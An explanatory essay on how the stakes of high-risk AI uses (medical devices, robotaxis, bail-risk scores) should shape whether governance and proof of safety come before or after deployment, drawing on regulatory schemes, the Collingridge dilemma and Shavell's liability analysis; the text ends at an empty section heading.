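# How stakes should set the order of governance and deployment in high-risk uses of AI

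## Governing before deployment and governing after it

The governance of high-risk AI consists of the laws, duties and public bodies that determine when a system that could injure, misdiagnose or jail someone may enter use, and what happens if it does harm. Much of the disagreement in the field is about which rules, and how much evidence of safety, should come before the first use, and which can come later. American law treats a new heart device, a robotaxi and a bail-risk score quite differently on this point.

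The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts a heart device that a patient's life depends on in Class III, its strictest class of medical device. According to the agency's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, the maker must get FDA approval before marketing the device, which requires sufficient valid scientific evidence that it is safe and effective for its intended use. That evidence comes from laboratory studies and trials on patients. The FDA must also conclude that the device's probable benefits outweigh its probable risks.

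A robotaxi does not have to pass any such gate. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, wipers, lighting and mirrors. The maker certifies that its vehicle complies, and the agency does its own compliance testing (NHTSA 2020). On 3 September 2026 Tesla began offering rides in Austin, Texas, in the Cybercab, a two-seater without steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that the cars met every applicable standard, and it sent out dozens of them, according to NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026). The same day the agency opened an audit of that certification, partly to review how far Tesla had relied on deciding that some standards did not apply to such a car (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). No federal standard yet covers the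 driving itself, and the agency began work on one only in March 2026 (NHTSA, *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance*, 2026). Tesla's certificate therefore covered the car but not how well the software drives it.

A bail-risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit a new crime if released before trial. Some states require the tool that produces the score to be approved by a judicial body or validated, which means checking its scores against what defendants went on to do. In California, pretrial agencies that used a tool had until 1 July 2021 to validate it and must revalidate it at least every three years, according to California Courts' *Pretrial Release*. A tool could therefore inform decisions about jail for some time before anyone had to validate it.

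### The instruments on each side

Deployment is the use of a system on real cases where its output can affect somebody. It starts before general use, which begins when the system becomes available to everyone it is meant for. For example, patients in a clinical trial have the heart device implanted before the FDA decides whether to approve it. Ex ante governance applies before general use, and ex post governance applies to a system already in use. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) gives FDA review as an example of ex ante governance and medical malpractice law as an example of ex post governance.

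The broadest way to govern a system before deployment is up-front certification, which is a finding, made before general use, that the system meets a stated standard. Under approval, a public authority makes that finding after examining the evidence. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers such a regime for AI models, based on the FDA's multi-stage review of new drugs. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its own product meets the standard, and the authority checks only afterwards. A licence differs slightly in that it permits a firm or person to carry on an activity on stated terms, and the authority can withdraw it.

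Once a system is in use, liability allows an injured person to claim compensation in court from whoever the law holds responsible, and a recall obliges the maker to repair or take back what it has sold. Post-market monitoring, the systematic collection of evidence on how a system performs in use, supplies much of what courts and regulators need to act. Companies in the United States reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems from mid-June to the end of 2025, and 787 involving driver-assistance systems. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration writes that, by July 2026, its follow-up with those companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

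Most regimes govern both before and after deployment. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes the sequence in the European Union's AI Act. Before a high-risk system can go to market, its provider must put it through a conformity assessment, register it in an EU database and sign a declaration of conformity. Authorities then oversee the system, the organisations that use it report serious incidents, and it must be assessed again if it changes substantially. Monitoring after deployment has a narrow purpose. As *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains, it lets providers evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements.

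Governance instruments can be much weaker in practice than on paper. For some high-risk systems, providers carry out the EU assessment themselves as an internal control, and *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) points out that adding documents to this process does not necessarily provide independent verification. According to the same paper, the value of incident reporting depends on how many incidents the reports cover, how fast they arrive, whether anyone can trace the harm to its cause, and whether the regulator has the capacity to respond. Strict approval before deployment can also weaken accountability afterward. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* reports that approval of a Class III device under earlier FDA rules could shield its maker from some claims by injured patients.

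### Rules in place and proof in hand

People arguing about the order of governance and deployment tend to conflate two questions: whether rules and responsible bodies must exist before use, and whether safety must be proven before use.

Governance is in place when, before use begins, someone is legally answerable for the system, someone has a duty to report harms, and an authority can stop it. Tools that are used only after harm occurs must also be set up before deployment. A recall follows a crash, but the power to demand the recall and the duty to report the crash must exist before the crash happens. Until the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued its standing order on crash reports in 2021, it learned of crashes involving automation haphazardly, from the media, police referrals or companies that chose to tell it.

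Proof means that somebody has gathered evidence, and somebody has judged it good enough against a standard, before a system goes into general use. A country can have complete rules on who is responsible for a system without requiring any of that evidence in advance, or require the evidence without appointing anybody to act when the system later fails.

The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019), as introduced, would have barred the state and its subdivisions from using a pretrial algorithm until formal tests had shown that it predicted equally well for people inside and outside legally protected classes, with balanced error rates. The public body that wanted the tool would have had to run the tests itself and publish the report. The bill named no agency to approve the results, collect reports of harm or withdraw a failing tool.

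The bill never became law in that form. Its sponsor recalled in Law360's *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* that the biggest pushback came when it emerged that nobody could show the tools to be free of bias. The version that took effect on 1 July 2019 requires transparency instead. The privacy group EPIC welcomed it in *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019). According to the text on FindLaw, a party to a criminal case can review the data and calculations behind the defendant's score, and a builder cannot claim trade secrecy.

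The U.S. survey *Many states require or recommend the use of a pretrial RAT* found that, in the fall of 2019, local courts in New Orleans and in Jefferson and Lafayette Parishes, Louisiana, were using risk assessment tools (RATs) with no specific legal requirement or recommendation to do so.

| | Proof required before general use | No proof required before general use |
|---|---|---|
| **Governance in place** | A Class III heart device: the FDA judges the evidence first, and the maker may not market a device that fails | The Tesla Cybercab: the maker certifies itself and must report crashes, and NHTSA can investigate |
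| **Governance not in place** | Idaho's 2019 bill as introduced: no use before a test for bias, but no body to oversee use afterwards | Pretrial tools in three Louisiana jurisdictions in 2019: in use without a specific state mandate |

Only the heart device clearly fits its cell. The Idaho example fits less well because it is a bill, its test concerned bias rather than safety in general, and a court might have enforced the ban even though the text named no regulator. The Louisiana example fits even less well because the survey looked at whether the law called for the tools, which does not rule out local safeguards, and a judge remained answerable for each bail decision. Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* nevertheless gives broader support for the general picture. It listed ten requirements that a jurisdiction should weigh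 before using such tools any further, and called them largely unfulfilled at a time when several jurisdictions had already made the tools compulsory.

Tesla may hold a great deal of evidence about the Cybercab, and the audit is partly meant to find out whether it does. But the law did not require anyone outside the company to examine that evidence before the first passenger got in. Tesla's rival Zoox instead petitioned NHTSA for an exemption, which it obtained in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). To grant an exemption, the agency must invite public comment and make its own findings, for instance that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards. The two companies faced quite different scrutiny before deployment because they chose different legal routes, not because anyone had established that one vehicle was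 more dangerous than the other.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The order of governance and deployment matters because mistakes are usually harder to correct late than early. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, he wrote, society can still steer it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", a line Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Because of this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, people who favor waiting worry that early rules may aim at the wrong harms, while people who favor acting early worry that later rules may be impractical to apply.

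The second half of Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology is hard to change once it is widely used, which he attributed to entrenchment. As people adjust to the technology, firms invest in it, institutions reorganise around it, and some groups come to benefit from keeping it as it is. A city can easily do without a few dozen robotaxis, but would find this much harder if it had closed bus routes because of them.

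Writers on AI see the problem as worse in their field. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that continuous deployment in high-stakes sectors means people may recognise the consequences only after significant harm. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) adds the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change. These difficulties are separable, because a legislature that kept up with technical change would still lack knowledge that comes only after years of use.

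Collingridge's response to the dilemma, as Genus and Stirling reconstruct it, was to prefer decisions that people can take in small steps and undo. He measured this by "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that turns out to be wrong. A technology is tolerant of error when people can discover and remedy a mistake quickly, and when the mistake costs little more than the correct choice would have. Large units, long lead times and dependence on special infrastructure make a technology less tolerant of error. Genus and Stirling also note that Collingridge wanted the people whom a technology affects to have a say, but did not explain how to identify them in advance or how to give them real influence.

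The dilemma has been less severe in practice than its bleakest reading suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that the tension between knowledge and control is real and widespread but varies greatly from case to case. Where people already understand how a harm comes about, regulators know something about a new technology's risks from the start, because a familiar pollutant does the same damage whatever machine emits it. On this account, civil aviation and nuclear power succeeded despite poor knowledge of rare disasters because a small number of competent operators could build in many layers of precaution. Control has gone worse where how the harm arose had yet to be discovered, or where the harm depended on how people responded to the technology.

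If that is right, the dilemma should affect the three products differently. Collisions are a well-understood harm, whether a person or a machine is driving. A bail score has an effect only through a judge's reaction, which is hard to predict. The article also places artificial intelligence as a whole among the technologies defined so loosely that one name covers very different risks, which is a reason to consider the order of governance and deployment separately for each use.

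### Staged deployment as a third course

Staged deployment falls between requiring proof before any general use and making corrections after it. Use begins with few cases or close supervision and widens only when set conditions are met. The first stage can be shadow mode, in which the system runs on real cases but its output affects nobody. For example, a program might read a hospital's scans for some months while the doctors decide without seeing its answers. In later stages the output affects decisions, at first for a few people. A stopping rule halts or narrows the deployment if a condition fixed in advance is met.

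In Collingridge's terms, limited early deployment is attractive because people can learn from real use what nobody knew at the start, while few people are exposed and little depends on the system.

NHTSA has moved towards this model for automated vehicles that need an exemption from existing standards. It used to attach conditions to exemptions only rarely, and when it did, it fixed them for the life of the vehicle. Since June 2025 it has paired exemptions with an "operational authorization" that matches what the driving system can currently do. The maker may start commercial service at once within those limits and apply later for wider ones, so a small, low-speed service in one district can grow. The agency can also change the terms if safety problems appear. Its notice gives much less detail about what evidence a company should need to get wider limits.

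Tesla told the agency that it would expand the Cybercab service gradually. A gradual rollout on the company's own timetable resembles staged deployment, but it has no set conditions for expansion and no one with the authority to refuse the next stage. Staged deployment needs governance in place from the first day, even though proof accumulates along the way, because the earliest users encounter the system before most of that proof exists. Patients in a heart-device trial do too, but they have signed a consent form, unlike pedestrians crossing in front of a robotaxi.

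## What makes the stakes of a use high

Besides consent, the stakes of a use depend on how badly an error can hurt someone, how many people it can affect, and whether anyone would notice it. Laws and standards usually combine such factors into a single grade, but they do not all include the same ones, so a use can rank low under one scheme and high under another.

### The parts of stakes

*Severity* is how badly a single error can hurt one person if nobody catches it. It doesn't include how likely the error is, which is often hard to estimate for software. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, sees no broad consensus on how to estimate the probability that software will fail. Its *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) suggests setting that probability to 1 and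 estimating only the probabilities of the other steps that lead to harm, which might include a doctor acting on the wrong answer.

*Reversibility* is how fully and how easily someone can put the harmed person back where they would have been without the error. It differs from duration. A weekend in jail is short but nobody can give it back, while a benefit wrongly refused for years can still be paid in full. It also differs from how easily a deployment can be reversed, which is the subject of Collingridge's control cost. A carmaker may be able to withdraw a faulty program overnight, but doing so does not undo the injuries the program has already caused.

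The *number exposed* is how many people the system's output can affect in a given period, including people who never chose to use it. *Correlation* is the tendency of errors to happen together, typically because many copies run the same software. Suppose 10,000 cars each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous failure each day. If the failures are independent, an average of one car fails per day, and ten or more fail on fewer than one day in a million. If the cars all fail together, for instance because of one bad update, all 10,000 fail on an average of one day in 10,000 and none fail on the other days.

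If each of N cars fails with probability p, and any two failures have correlation ρ, the expected number of failures is Np whatever ρ is, but the variance is Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]. With 10,000 cars, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the standard deviation about ten times as large as it would be with independent failures. Hospitals and recall teams can cope with one failure a day much more easily than with thousands in an afternoon.

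*Speed* is the time between the error and the harm. *Visibility* is the chance that someone notices the harm and traces it to the system within a given time. Machines that move tend to do harm quickly. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, warn that bias in a peacekeeping robot, unlike bias in a purely virtual system, could have immediate and irreversible physical consequences. Fast harm is not always visible, though. A defendant whom a judge wrongly detains suffers at once, but nobody sees whether that person would have returned to court.

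*Consent* means that the people at risk knew about the system, agreed to its use, and could have refused without losing something they need. A robotaxi passenger might meet all three conditions, but a defendant usually cannot refuse a bail score.

IMDRF distinguishes four degrees of a system's *freedom to act without a person*. Non-autonomous software produces output that a person considers before deciding anything. Supervised software takes effect without approval, but a person watches and can stop it. Conditionally autonomous software acts alone only in some cases, for example when it clears normal findings and sends abnormal ones to a clinician. Autonomous software acts without human intervention.

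Finally, the *stakes of not deploying* are the harms of present practice (the baseline) that the system would prevent. If a hospital has no radiologist at night, patients may die because of the delay in reading their scans.

The expected harm is the severity multiplied by the number of people exposed and the error rate, and it can be compared with the harm of not deploying. The other factors mostly affect whether anyone can limit the harm and whether it is fair to impose it.

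### Four grading schemes

IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) sorts medical software into four categories, of which IV has the highest impact. The category depends on the patient's condition and on what people do with the output.

| What the output does | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Treats or diagnoses** | IV | III | II |
| **Drives clinical management** | III | II | I |
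| **Informs clinical management** | II | I | I |

A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. In a serious condition, accuracy still matters a great deal, for instance to avoid a needless biopsy, but there is normally more time. Non-serious conditions progress slowly and predictably and need only minor treatment. An output that treats or diagnoses leads to immediate or near-term action. One that drives clinical management, such as triage, guides the next test or treatment. One that informs does not trigger any action soon. Software that distinguishes between types of stroke so doctors can choose a treatment is in Category IV, while software that stores old blood pressure readings for later review by a doctor is in Category I.

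IMDRF names two other factors that affect patient safety, the user's ability to detect a wrong output and the benefit over the baseline, but neither sets the category directly. Detectability affects it indirectly, because IMDRF assumes in defining the two milder conditions that a slower disease gives the user a chance to spot a bad recommendation. IMDRF also treats a serious condition as critical if lay people will use the software without professional support.

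The matrix is not a legal classification, although the FDA shows it on its website. In its 2025 guidance, IMDRF supplements the matrix by asking makers to describe several more features, such as autonomy and how widely an update spreads. It does not prescribe a single "correct" category for any device.

Carmakers use ISO 26262, an international standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronics or software malfunction. Under the 2018 edition, engineers rate each hazard on three scales:

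- Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive).
- Exposure runs from E1 to E4, according to how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. E4 means more than a tenth of its operating time.
- Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% could.

A hazard that scores zero on any scale receives no grade. Otherwise, the standard's lookup table is equivalent to adding the three scores. A total of 10 gives Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) D, the strictest, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough. The level determines how rigorously the maker must design and test the part, but has no bearing on whether a regulator allows the car on the road.

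If a steering fault could kill (S3) in everyday driving (E4) but nearly every driver could correct it (C1), the ratings total 8, which is level B. With nobody at the wheel, the same fault is probably C3, which makes it level D. The standard therefore accounts rather well for the loss of a human safeguard. It does not account for fleet size, because engineers must ignore how many vehicles carry the part when they rate exposure. It also leaves out software that works as designed but drives badly, which a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers.

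Canada grades the automated systems that its federal departments use in decisions about people's rights, privileges or interests. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says that this covers even a score that an officer merely sees before deciding, and a pilot that affects real clients. The department answers a questionnaire, and the score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the system's impact level. Scores up to 25% are Level I (little or no impact), up to 50% Level II (moderate), up to 75% Level III (high), and above 75% Level IV (very high).

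The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* tied these levels closely to reversibility and duration, from "reversible and brief" at Level I to "irreversible and perpetual" at Level IV. It required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, and a Level IV system also needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The draft in the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept both requirements and added the context and the data to the description of each level. The government amended the directive and the questionnaire on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

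The scoring does not fully match the descriptions. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. The data section is worth up to 55 points, and the impact section, which includes the questions about reversibility and duration, up to 52. The type of decision adds at most 8. A project with the maximum for both impact and decision and no other points would score 60, or about 36%, which is Level II. Any real project would score some points elsewhere, but a use can clearly do grave and permanent harm without reaching the top level.

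Two scoring rules lower grades further. A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. If its safeguards earn at least 80% of the available mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its risk score, so a project with 130 points drops from Level IV to Level III. IMDRF, by contrast, says categorization should come before any risk controls.

The Algorithmic Impact Assessment's questions cover more aspects of stakes than the other schemes do. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes a question on the consequences of not deploying the system, although the answer options are about late, costly or poorer service. Another question is about the proportion of clients the system will cover, so the answer can be the same for a program with 40 clients and one with four million.

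The European Union's AI Act uses lists to classify uses of AI by risk. Its high-risk list includes safety components of products, law enforcement and the administration of justice, and a shorter list covers banned uses. The European Commission must consider how reversible a use's errors are, among other factors, when it adds the use to the high-risk list. Once the use is listed, however, reversibility does not affect its class.

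### Three uses under the four schemes

Suppose one program prescribes acne cream based on photos of a patient's skin, with no doctor involved. Another moves any chest X-ray that suggests a collapsed lung to the top of an emergency department's queue, but a radiologist still reads every X-ray the same day. A third gives a judge a score for a defendant asking for bail.

Most of the grades below apply a scheme outside its legal scope. ISO 26262 applies only to vehicles, IMDRF's matrix only to medical software, and Canada's directive only to federal departments. The Canadian row uses the descriptions of the levels instead of the points, because the points would depend on details of each project.

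| | Acne cream | X-ray triage | Bail score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IMDRF matrix** | II: treats a non-serious condition | III: drives management of a critical condition | III, if loss of liberty counts as critical |
| **ISO 26262** | QM: S1, E4, C1 | ASIL B: S3, E3, C2 | No level for wrongful detention, which is not a bodily injury |
| **Canada** | Level I | Level III or IV | Level III |
| **EU AI Act** | Probably high-risk, as a medical device that needs outside assessment | High-risk, for the same reason | High-risk, or banned if it rests on profiling alone |

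The widest disagreement is over the bail score. A jurisdiction that borrowed a scheme built around bodily injury would count one of the two possible errors, releasing someone who then commits a violent crime, but not the other, keeping someone in jail for months for no good reason.

The acne program is the only one of the three that acts without a person, yet it gets the lowest grade under every framework that assigns grades. That seems right for a cream, since a patient who gets a rash can stop using it. But suppose the program instead prescribes isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects. The disease is still acne, so IMDRF's matrix still points to Category II, unless the grader argues that such a drug is more than a minor treatment. Under ISO 26262 the severity becomes S3, and with E4 and C2 the hazard rises from QM to ASIL C. In Canada's terms the harm is now irreversible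 and perpetual. The matrix doesn't reflect the change because its columns describe how sick the patient is, and the danger here comes from the treatment.

The X-ray program is hard to place on Canada's scale because most errors would only delay a patient by an hour or two, while a few could kill. The scale describes each level by the impacts a decision will "likely" have. A grader who considers the usual error would choose a lower level than one who considers the worst error.

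The AI Act puts all three in the same class, or the bail score above the others.

### Why equal severity can call for different sequences

A second version of the X-ray program also checks for collapsed lungs, and differs only in that it files away the films it classifies as normal without a radiologist opening them. In both versions, the worst result of a miss is a death, but the hospital finds out about the miss in different ways.

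Suppose the program handles 200 films a day and misses a collapsed lung once in every 1,000 films, or once every five days. The hospital's rule is to halt the program after three known misses. In the original version, the radiologist finds each miss within hours, so the program stops after about 15 days, with three patients' care delayed. In the new version, the hospital learns of a miss only if the patient comes back and someone looks up the old film. If that happens for one miss in ten, and takes a month, the hospital learns of the third miss after about 180 days, when the program has already missed 36 collapsed lungs.

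These numbers are invented, but most other choices would still leave a gap between the two versions. The original program could reasonably start in small monitored stages, because monitoring would catch a bad result early. The new one needs evidence before anyone stops reading the films, and the hospital could gather that evidence in shadow mode. The new version arguably moves up to Category IV in IMDRF's matrix because it now diagnoses, but a hospital can't conclude from a higher category alone that monitoring would fail.

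Reversibility also matters, because stopping a system when monitoring reveals a fault protects only the people who come next. A department that discovers it wrongly refused 500 benefit claims can repair much of the harm by paying them with interest, but after 500 wrongful detentions it can only apologize and perhaps pay compensation. Where harm is irreversible, monitoring has to detect faults while few people have been exposed. If the harm is also invisible, a longer trial does not help, because the outcomes that would reveal the errors are never observed.

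Early deployment can be unsafe even when harm is easy to see. Car crashes are highly visible, but if a carmaker sends a faulty update to its entire fleet overnight, many people may already have been hurt by the time the first crash is reported. Staged deployment works only when harm is visible and failures are unlikely to happen everywhere at once, and updates have to be staged as well as the original launch.

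### Is a single tier easier to enforce?

Regulators have a practical reason to prefer tiers to schemes with many factors. As Fry notes, they often have less time and money than the job requires, and tiers let them concentrate on the worst risks and leave other firms alone. A company can also look up its duties on a list, whereas it can dispute every factor in an eight-factor scheme. In Canada, departments answer 65 questions about their own projects, which leaves them a lot of room to answer in their own favor.

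The objection is a good one against grading every part of stakes separately, but it is a weaker case for a single tier that settles everything. Fry points out that EU countries evaluate food risks quite differently under the same regulations, so a uniform rule does not guarantee uniform enforcement. Fry also argues that for some AI technologies nobody can calculate the probability or size of the harm, in which case a tier is partly a guess, even if it looks precise. Separate scales can also work in practice, since carmakers have used three of them with a lookup table for years.

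A workable compromise would keep one tier to decide who must have governance in place, and add two questions to decide whether proof must come before use: how soon somebody would notice a harmful error and connect it with the system, and whether anyone could undo the harm. The deployer would have to answer in writing and name the person or body who would report the harm. If the deployer did not know an answer, the regulator would assume the worse one, which is the reverse of Canada's rule. IMDRF already takes a similar approach by putting software for several conditions into the highest category that any of them would require.

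This would delay some useful systems whose makers had simply not looked into the matter. Often they could find out fairly easily. Before buying any software, for example, a hospital can review its last fifty missed findings to see how its staff learned of them.

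## The argument that high stakes require governance first

Most people who want governance to come before deployment in dangerous uses rely on some form of this argument:

1. Some errors are grave, and nobody can undo them.
2. The threat of later lawsuits will not make companies careful enough to prevent those errors.
3. Control over a system weakens once people depend on it.
4. Rules made beforehand can screen out bad systems at an acceptable cost.

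Therefore, uses that can cause such errors need governance before deployment.

The argument's weaker conclusion is that governance must be in place before use begins. The stronger one is that somebody must also have proved the system safe. The best-known advocates want the stronger version, although several of their reasons support only the weaker one.

Few people deny that some AI errors are grave and permanent. But doctors, drivers and judges also make such errors, so the argument needs its other premises to show that governance should come before deployment.

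### Would lawsuits be enough?

The standard analysis of this question is *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. It compares controlling accidents by making injurers pay afterwards with controlling them by making injurers meet a safety standard. Which is better depends on four things: whether the regulator or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for all the harm it might do, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

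A companion paper, Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turns the first three into mathematics. A party spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The best level of care for society minimises

x + p(x)h.

A party that worries only about lawsuits minimises something smaller,

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y),

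where q is the chance that someone sues after an accident and y is what the party owns. It behaves as if the harm were only q · min(h, y). If q is below 1, or the harm exceeds the party's assets, it takes too little care.

A regulator can't tell how much harm each party might do, so it sets one standard for everyone, based on the average party. That standard is too strict for the safer parties and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

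In Shavell's numerical example, a party that spends x dollars on care has an e^(−x/10) chance of causing an accident, and the harm from an accident is equally likely to be any thousand-dollar amount from $10,000 to $100,000. The best uniform standard requires $86.12 of care. A party that could do $100,000 of harm should ideally spend about $92, which makes the chance of an accident 1 in 10,000. If it has $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of being sued, the threat of liability leads it to spend only about $80, and the chance of an accident rises to 1 in 3,000. Regulation alone does better than liability alone when all parties have $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of being sued, but worse when they all have $80,000 and a 90% chance.

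Shavell's main result is that using both regulation and liability is generally best. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need without liability, because the fear of lawsuits pushes most parties above the minimum. In the example with $80,000 and 90%, the best standard drops from $86.12 to $70. The regulator has to rely on the standard alone only when liability is very weak.

Courts could raise damages to make up for victims who don't manage to sue, but this works only if the injurer can pay. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) gives the general rule, which is to multiply damages by 1/q, where q is the probability that a victim sues. If only one victim in ten sues, the injurer pays ten times the harm. The remedy therefore fails for companies that could do more harm than they can pay for, which are the companies that most need to be deterred.

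The formula does not include the fourth factor, administrative cost. Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. But this money is spent only when harm occurs, while a regulator costs money every year.

Applied to three uses of AI, the four factors come out roughly like this:

| | Diagnostic tool | Robotaxi | Bail-risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
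| **Who knows the risk?** | The maker knows its test results and the hospital knows its patients | Mostly the company, from its driving logs | Nobody fully, because a jailed defendant has no chance to miss court |
| **Can the injurer pay?** | A hospital usually can, a start-up perhaps not | A large company can pay for a crash, but perhaps not for a fleet-wide failure | A county usually can, a small developer perhaps not |
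| **Can it escape suit?** | Often: harm surfaces late, and patients may not know that software read the scan | Rarely: there is a wreck, a police report and usually a recording | Nearly always: judges are immune from damages, and defendants can't show what would have happened without the score |
| **What do lawsuits cost?** | A lot, since malpractice cases need expert witnesses | Little for ordinary crashes, a lot if the dispute is about software | Little, because hardly anyone sues |

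The claim that lawsuits deter too little is therefore very plausible for the bail score, fairly plausible for the diagnostic tool and rather weak for the robotaxi. Yet the robotaxi is the most likely of the three to kill a bystander, so we can't judge whether liability will work from the severity of the harm alone.

The robotaxi has one further problem, which is that courts usually hold an injurer liable only if it was negligent, meaning less careful than it should have been. A company that takes due care owes nothing for the crashes that still happen, so it has no reason to count them when it decides how many cars to send out. Shavell shows that the negligence rule therefore leads to too much of a risky activity, even when everyone takes due care. Strict liability, which makes the company pay for every crash it causes, would solve this if the company could pay.

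Shavell's model offers less support than one might expect for requiring proof of safety before use. Its regulator requires a party to take precautions before doing business, such as pasteurising milk by a set method, but does not require the party to prove how few people will fall ill. The model also assumes that at least one side knows something about the danger. In an extension, the regulator knows of a hazard that the parties can only estimate, and regulation does better when the hazard is much worse than they think. With a new AI system, the maker and the regulator may both be guessing. Fines and standards will not show them how dangerous the system is, so someone has to test it or watch it in use.

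### Two proposals for proof first

Andrew Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Department of Justice writing in a personal capacity, made the best-known American case for the strong version. *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposed a federal agency that would keep certain algorithms off the market until someone showed that they were safe and effective for their intended use and that adequate measures against misuse were in place. The agency would sort algorithms by how well people can predict and explain what they do. It would leave most software alone and scrutinize only the opaque, complex and dangerous algorithms. A blog post of the same name (Tutt, 2016) gave self-driving cars as an example of a use that might need trials before sale.

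Tutt suggested that a standard might require 95% statistical confidence that such a car would be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents and cause fewer than 80 injuries per 100 million miles. These accident and injury rates are based on American traffic in 2012. The agency could also limit its approval, for example to highway driving.

Tutt had three reasons for treating algorithms differently from most products. Buyers can't easily judge the safety of an opaque system. Some algorithms can do unusually serious harm. And that harm is hard to trace to a responsible person, because one company may sell the code, another may sell the training data, and a third may leave the final decision to a human. In Shavell's terms, this last reason means that q is low. It is a good argument for naming in advance who will answer for the system, but a less direct argument for requiring proof that the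 system is safe.

Tutt relied more on history than on theory. In 1937 an American company mixed an antibacterial drug with a sweet-tasting solvent without testing it for toxicity. The solvent poisoned and killed over a hundred people, many of them children. The next year Congress passed a law that included review before sale. Thalidomide, a sedative, later caused severe birth defects. The FDA delayed its approval for about a year, during which the danger became clear, and Congress tightened the rules again in 1962. Tutt expected algorithms to go through the same cycle unless an agency was created first.

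The 1937 case fits this account well, since even a crude test on animals would have revealed the poison. Thalidomide is more complicated. The existing approval requirement kept the drug off the American market, but the manufacturer had already given doctors tens of thousands of doses, which it could do without FDA oversight by calling the work an experiment. The lesson is that trials and pilots need governance as much as general release does, and it applies to any AI company that describes its first few thousand cases as a test.

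Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, go further and propose that high-risk AI be unlawful until its provider has justified it. To get a licence, the provider would have to show that the system was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. A public authority would decide based on a written justification, and the public could read at least a summary.

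The main reason advocates give for putting governance first is that companies have more knowledge and money than the authorities who supervise them. Companies can treat a modest fine as a cost of doing business, and litigation can take years to set a precedent. If the company bears the burden of proof, the regulator doesn't have to reconstruct what went wrong inside a system it can't see into. Advocates also want regulators to control what a system is used for. An authority might license facial recognition to find terrorists but not to ticket speeders, even if it worked equally well for both. Monitoring error rates after launch would not settle which uses to allow.

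A bail score could predict accurately and still be something a community does not want its courts to use. Licensing has the advantage that it can take this into account, but a legislature could also decide which purposes to allow without requiring proof of safety for each product.

### When people already depend on the system

The claim that control weakens after launch restates the Collingridge dilemma. Malgieri and Pasquale add a recent example. In early 2023 the Italian data protection authority acted against Replika, a companion chatbot, and then against ChatGPT. They think the regulator was right to act, but they report that many users suffered emotional distress or other significant harm when the services were cut back. People would be harmed whether the regulator left the systems in use or stopped them.

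Tutt makes a related point against those who think it is too early to regulate. He argues that because algorithms develop so fast, society may go from "too soon" to "too late" with hardly any time in between.

Neither point shows that control disappears. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's privacy controls and restored the service in Italy after about a month, so a regulator could still win concessions from a company with a very large user base. It is also unclear that requiring proof first is the natural remedy. Control gets harder as more people come to rely on a system, and limiting the number of users would keep that problem small while evidence came in.

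Malgieri and Pasquale's own transition plan would apply first to the largest companies, to avoid burdening small firms. In their example, a provider must show basic fairness, accuracy and validity once its system affects over a million people, but by then it already has users whom a ban would hurt. They recognize that size is a poor guide to danger, and mention a start-up that scores students. But they ask for "nuanced" regimes rather than exemptions, which leaves open what the start-up would have to prove before it scored anyone.

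### What does screening cost?

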